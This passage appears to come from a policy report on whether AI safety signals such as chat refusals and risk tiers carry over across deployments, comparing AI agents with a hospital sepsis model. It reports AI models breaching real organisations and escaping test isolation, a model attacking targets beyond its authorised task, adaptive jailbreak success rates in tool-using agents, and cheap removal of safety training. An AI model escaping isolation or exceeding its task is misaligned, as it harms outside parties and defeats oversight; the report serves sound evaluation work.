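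These experiments measured the signal again in the new setting. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined the link between signal and harm by testing whether a refusal in chat predicts safe behaviour with tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: one for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one that also put pressure on the model. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected patient data or left out a required approval.

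| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, ordinary prompt | Unsafe tool calls, under pressure | Refused in chat but unsafe with tools (ordinary prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 68% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 15% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 45% | 29% |

The last column counts only requests that the model had refused in chat. Qwen refused 289 of the 384, and 150 of those still led to an unsafe call. A regulator who relied on the chat test would have rated Llama and Qwen about equally safe, although Qwen made nearly twice as many unsafe calls.

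Command R has the best figures because it seldom calls tools, even for harmless requests. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A firm that got it to use tools more often might lose most of the apparent safety.

The deploying firm's instructions, often written after the developer has finished testing, also matter. When they included safety reminders, the share of Gemma's chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3%. When they encouraged tool use, Mistral's share rose from 25% to 49%.

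Gupta and colleagues also examined a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker with tools than in chat, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring it to its chat level prevented some unsafe calls, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all, so the weaker pattern only partly explains the unsafe calls.

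The comparison is imperfect because the versions with tools named particular tools, which changed the wording along with the setting. All five models are also open and well behind today's leading ones. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that newer models may hold up better against direct requests, but not necessarily against a persistent attacker.

### A risk score in new hospitals

Hospitals faced this problem before AI regulators did. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

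The sepsis model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than its developer had reported. AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, so the likelihood ratio of an alert was only about 1.9.

Part of the disagreement was about what to count as sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. AI companies could similarly disagree about which outcomes to count, because an agent's signals may predict customer complaints well and undetected financial losses badly.

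Patients also differ between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals. The model did worse at those where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across published evaluations.

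The link between a signal and an outcome can differ even between departments of one hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Departments with fewer patients produce fewer significant results, which may explain some of the difference.

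Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust with their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 patient visits to four health systems that had each made this adjustment. The AUC was much better, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, but the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied widely across the systems.

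| Health system | Sepsis rate | Score that catches 60% of cases | Likelihood ratio | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 5 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 15 | 20% |

The likelihood ratios were calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer. The local adjustment may explain some of the variation in cut-offs, because the four systems no longer used exactly the same model.

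### The same signal with a tenth of the dangerous agents

MetroHealth's alerts had three times the likelihood ratio of Oregon's, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis because its base rate of sepsis was less than a third of Oregon's.

Suppose a regulator applies the same signal, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, to a second register of 1,000 agents, of which two are dangerous instead of 20. The signal flags about 102 agents (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 998), and fewer than 2% of them are dangerous, compared with 16% in the first register.

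The number of flagged agents falls only from 116 to 102, so a regulator who looked only at the length of the list would hardly notice the change. But at $100,000 per inspection, the cost of finding each dangerous agent would rise from $640,000 to about $5.6 million. The signal would need a specificity of about 99% for the flagged group to contain the same share of dangerous agents as before.

The unflagged group becomes less safe when a larger share of agents is dangerous. If 200 of the 1,000 agents were dangerous, the signal would leave 740 unflagged, including 20 dangerous ones. That is 2.7%, so a regulator who exempted unflagged agents from inspection there would be exempting a riskier group than the entire original register.

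These calculations keep the likelihood ratio fixed, but the nine-hospital study suggests that the base rate and the likelihood ratio can change together. A regulator who corrects only for the base rate may still be wrong.

### When the recorded setting is wrong

The record of a deployment can be wrong from the start, even if the deployment hasn't changed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some of them as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by escaping a test environment that was also supposed to be isolated.

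A scheme based on permissions would normally put an isolated test system in a low tier, because it can't affect anyone outside. If the system isn't actually isolated, the tier is wrong from the first day, however accurately testers have measured the model. For example, if a register lists 150 agents as isolated and 4% of those entries are wrong, six agents with access to outside systems would be in the lowest tier, and nobody would have a reason to look at them.

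Inspectors can check isolation without studying the model by running a harmless program in the agent's environment that tries to contact a server they control. If the server receives a message, the record that the agent is isolated is wrong. The check covers only the routes that the inspectors think of, so a very capable model may find another. It would be safer to assign such models a tier before testing starts, as if the isolation could fail.

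### When to assign the tier again

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) tests this definition on invented cases. (CERRE is a think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series.) In one, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then later uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis. These changes are probably substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, or uses the vendor's settings to lower the score needed for the shortlist.

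In another case, one of a hospital's four AI systems estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first system's provider recalibrates it in a planned update, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives risk estimates unlike those its provider tested it on, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has changed the alarm system, and the planned update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, so no rule clearly requires a new assessment of either system.

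General-purpose assistants are harder still, because they have no original assessment to compare with. CERRE gives the example of staff who use a company's assistant to summarise CVs and then start using it to compare candidates. The use becomes high-risk without anyone deciding to deploy the assistant for that purpose. A strict rule would cover this case, but it could also give many ordinary employers the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

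*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, proposes two ways to decide when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. A regulator can test the original and modified versions and compare their behaviour, or estimate the change from proxies such as the amount of fine-tuning data and compute.

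The direct comparison can use overall ability or individual answers, and the two can give different results. Two versions that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly have the same score, but if they fail on no questions in common, 40 of the 100 results have changed. A firm that relied on the old version for the 20 questions that only the new one gets wrong would find the new one much worse.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold, which they regard as a policy decision. They also leave open how far to count parts of the system outside the model, a serious gap for anyone assigning tiers to deployed systems. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, harmful compliance rose from 2% to 72% even though the model inside DrugAgent was unchanged, so comparing the models alone would have found no difference.

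A rule for deployed systems could therefore list the events that call for a quick retest: a new model version, tool, permission, group of users or source of input, or the loss of a safeguard. The retest would use the agent as deployed. Even 50 requests can reveal a large change. If the agent helped with one harmful request before the change and ten after it, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but a rise from one to three could easily be. A large change would lead to a full reassessment. Quick retests would complement the alarms that track harm within one deployment, because they can find a problem before any user encounters it.

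### Open models that others alter

A regulator can ask the owner of a hosted model to retest it after every update. But anyone can download an open model's parameters, change them and share the result, and the original developer may never find out.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety evaluation of a released model doesn't apply to altered copies. They cite several experiments in which researchers cheaply removed models' safety training, in one case from Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. These experiments used older models, and Toh and Jain ran none of their own. Developers may since have made safeguards harder to remove, but a regulator should expect evidence of that before relying on it.

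EU rules could easily miss a change as cheap as removing a model's safeguards. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes the European Commission's July 2025 guidance on when a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The guidance sets an indicative threshold for the compute used in the modification, at one-third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that much compute would cost more than $2 million on Heim and Koessler's estimate. Someone could remove the safeguards for a tiny fraction of that and stay far below the threshold.

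Toh and Jain would test whether an open model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. A model whose safeguards fail could go provisionally into the next tier up. This seems reasonable, because removing a refusal does not remove the underlying ability, so the original capability test still gives a useful minimum for what the model can do. A copy could exceed that minimum if someone also trained it to be better at a dangerous task.

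### Whether rankings carry over

Defenders of signals can argue that the order of the systems by risk may stay the same across deployments, even though the absolute levels change. An inspectorate with staff for 40 inspections needs to know which 40 agents are the riskiest, but not the exact harm rate of any of them.

The results for the second sepsis model give this reply some support. Its scores ranked patients fairly well in all four health systems, but the right cut-off ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital could keep the score and choose its own cut-off.

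Lee and colleagues' results for the adaptive attack support it too. The table shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Setting | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 76% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
| Biomni | 76% | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| STELLA | 62% | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 58% | 38% | 28% | 8% |
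| CACTUS | 36% | 60% | 66% | 24% |

The models ranked in the same order in four of the five agents. Their ranking when tested outside an agent was a worse guide, because GPT-5.5 went from joint safest to second most vulnerable in those four agents.

Gupta and colleagues' five models follow a similar pattern. They ranked in the same order for unsafe tool calls with ordinary prompts and under pressure. But only five of the ten pairs of models kept their order between refusals in chat and safety with tools, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0. In these two small studies, rankings carried over between similar settings, but much less reliably from a chatbot to an agent.

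Two tests that seem to measure the same thing can also rank models differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often models went beyond the authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite order in a simulation. An early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Both results may be correct, because the tasks differed and the versions of Astra may have too. A regulator who saw only one result might assume that the same model was safer in both settings.

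Even if agents keep the same risk ranking in a new deployment, the ranking doesn't show how many are dangerous or whether a given agent meets a fixed limit, such as one harm in 1,000 sessions. A rule that puts the riskiest 10% in the top tier flags 100 of 1,000 agents whether two or 200 are dangerous.

A trial could test how well rankings carry over between deployments. Researchers would choose 30 agents from different tiers and run each in two settings, such as a hospital's help desk and a bank's, using simulated patients and accounts wherever mistakes could be serious. Evaluation awareness could distort the simulated results. People who didn't know the tiers would check 1,000 sessions from each agent in each setting. For an agent that causes harm in 1% of sessions, this would measure the rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Checking all 60,000 sessions by hand is expensive, but a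 second model could judge most of them if people checked enough to correct its errors.

The researchers would use Kendall's tau to compare the order of the agents in the two settings. With 30 agents, two unrelated orders would give a tau above 0.25 or below −0.25 only about one time in 20. With five models, as in Gupta and colleagues' study, unrelated orders often give values of 0.4. If tau were near 0.9 but the harm rates in the hospital were three times those in the bank, a regulator could use one ranking for both and set a separate cut-off for each. If tau were near 0, each agent would need a new test before it moved from the bank to the hospital.
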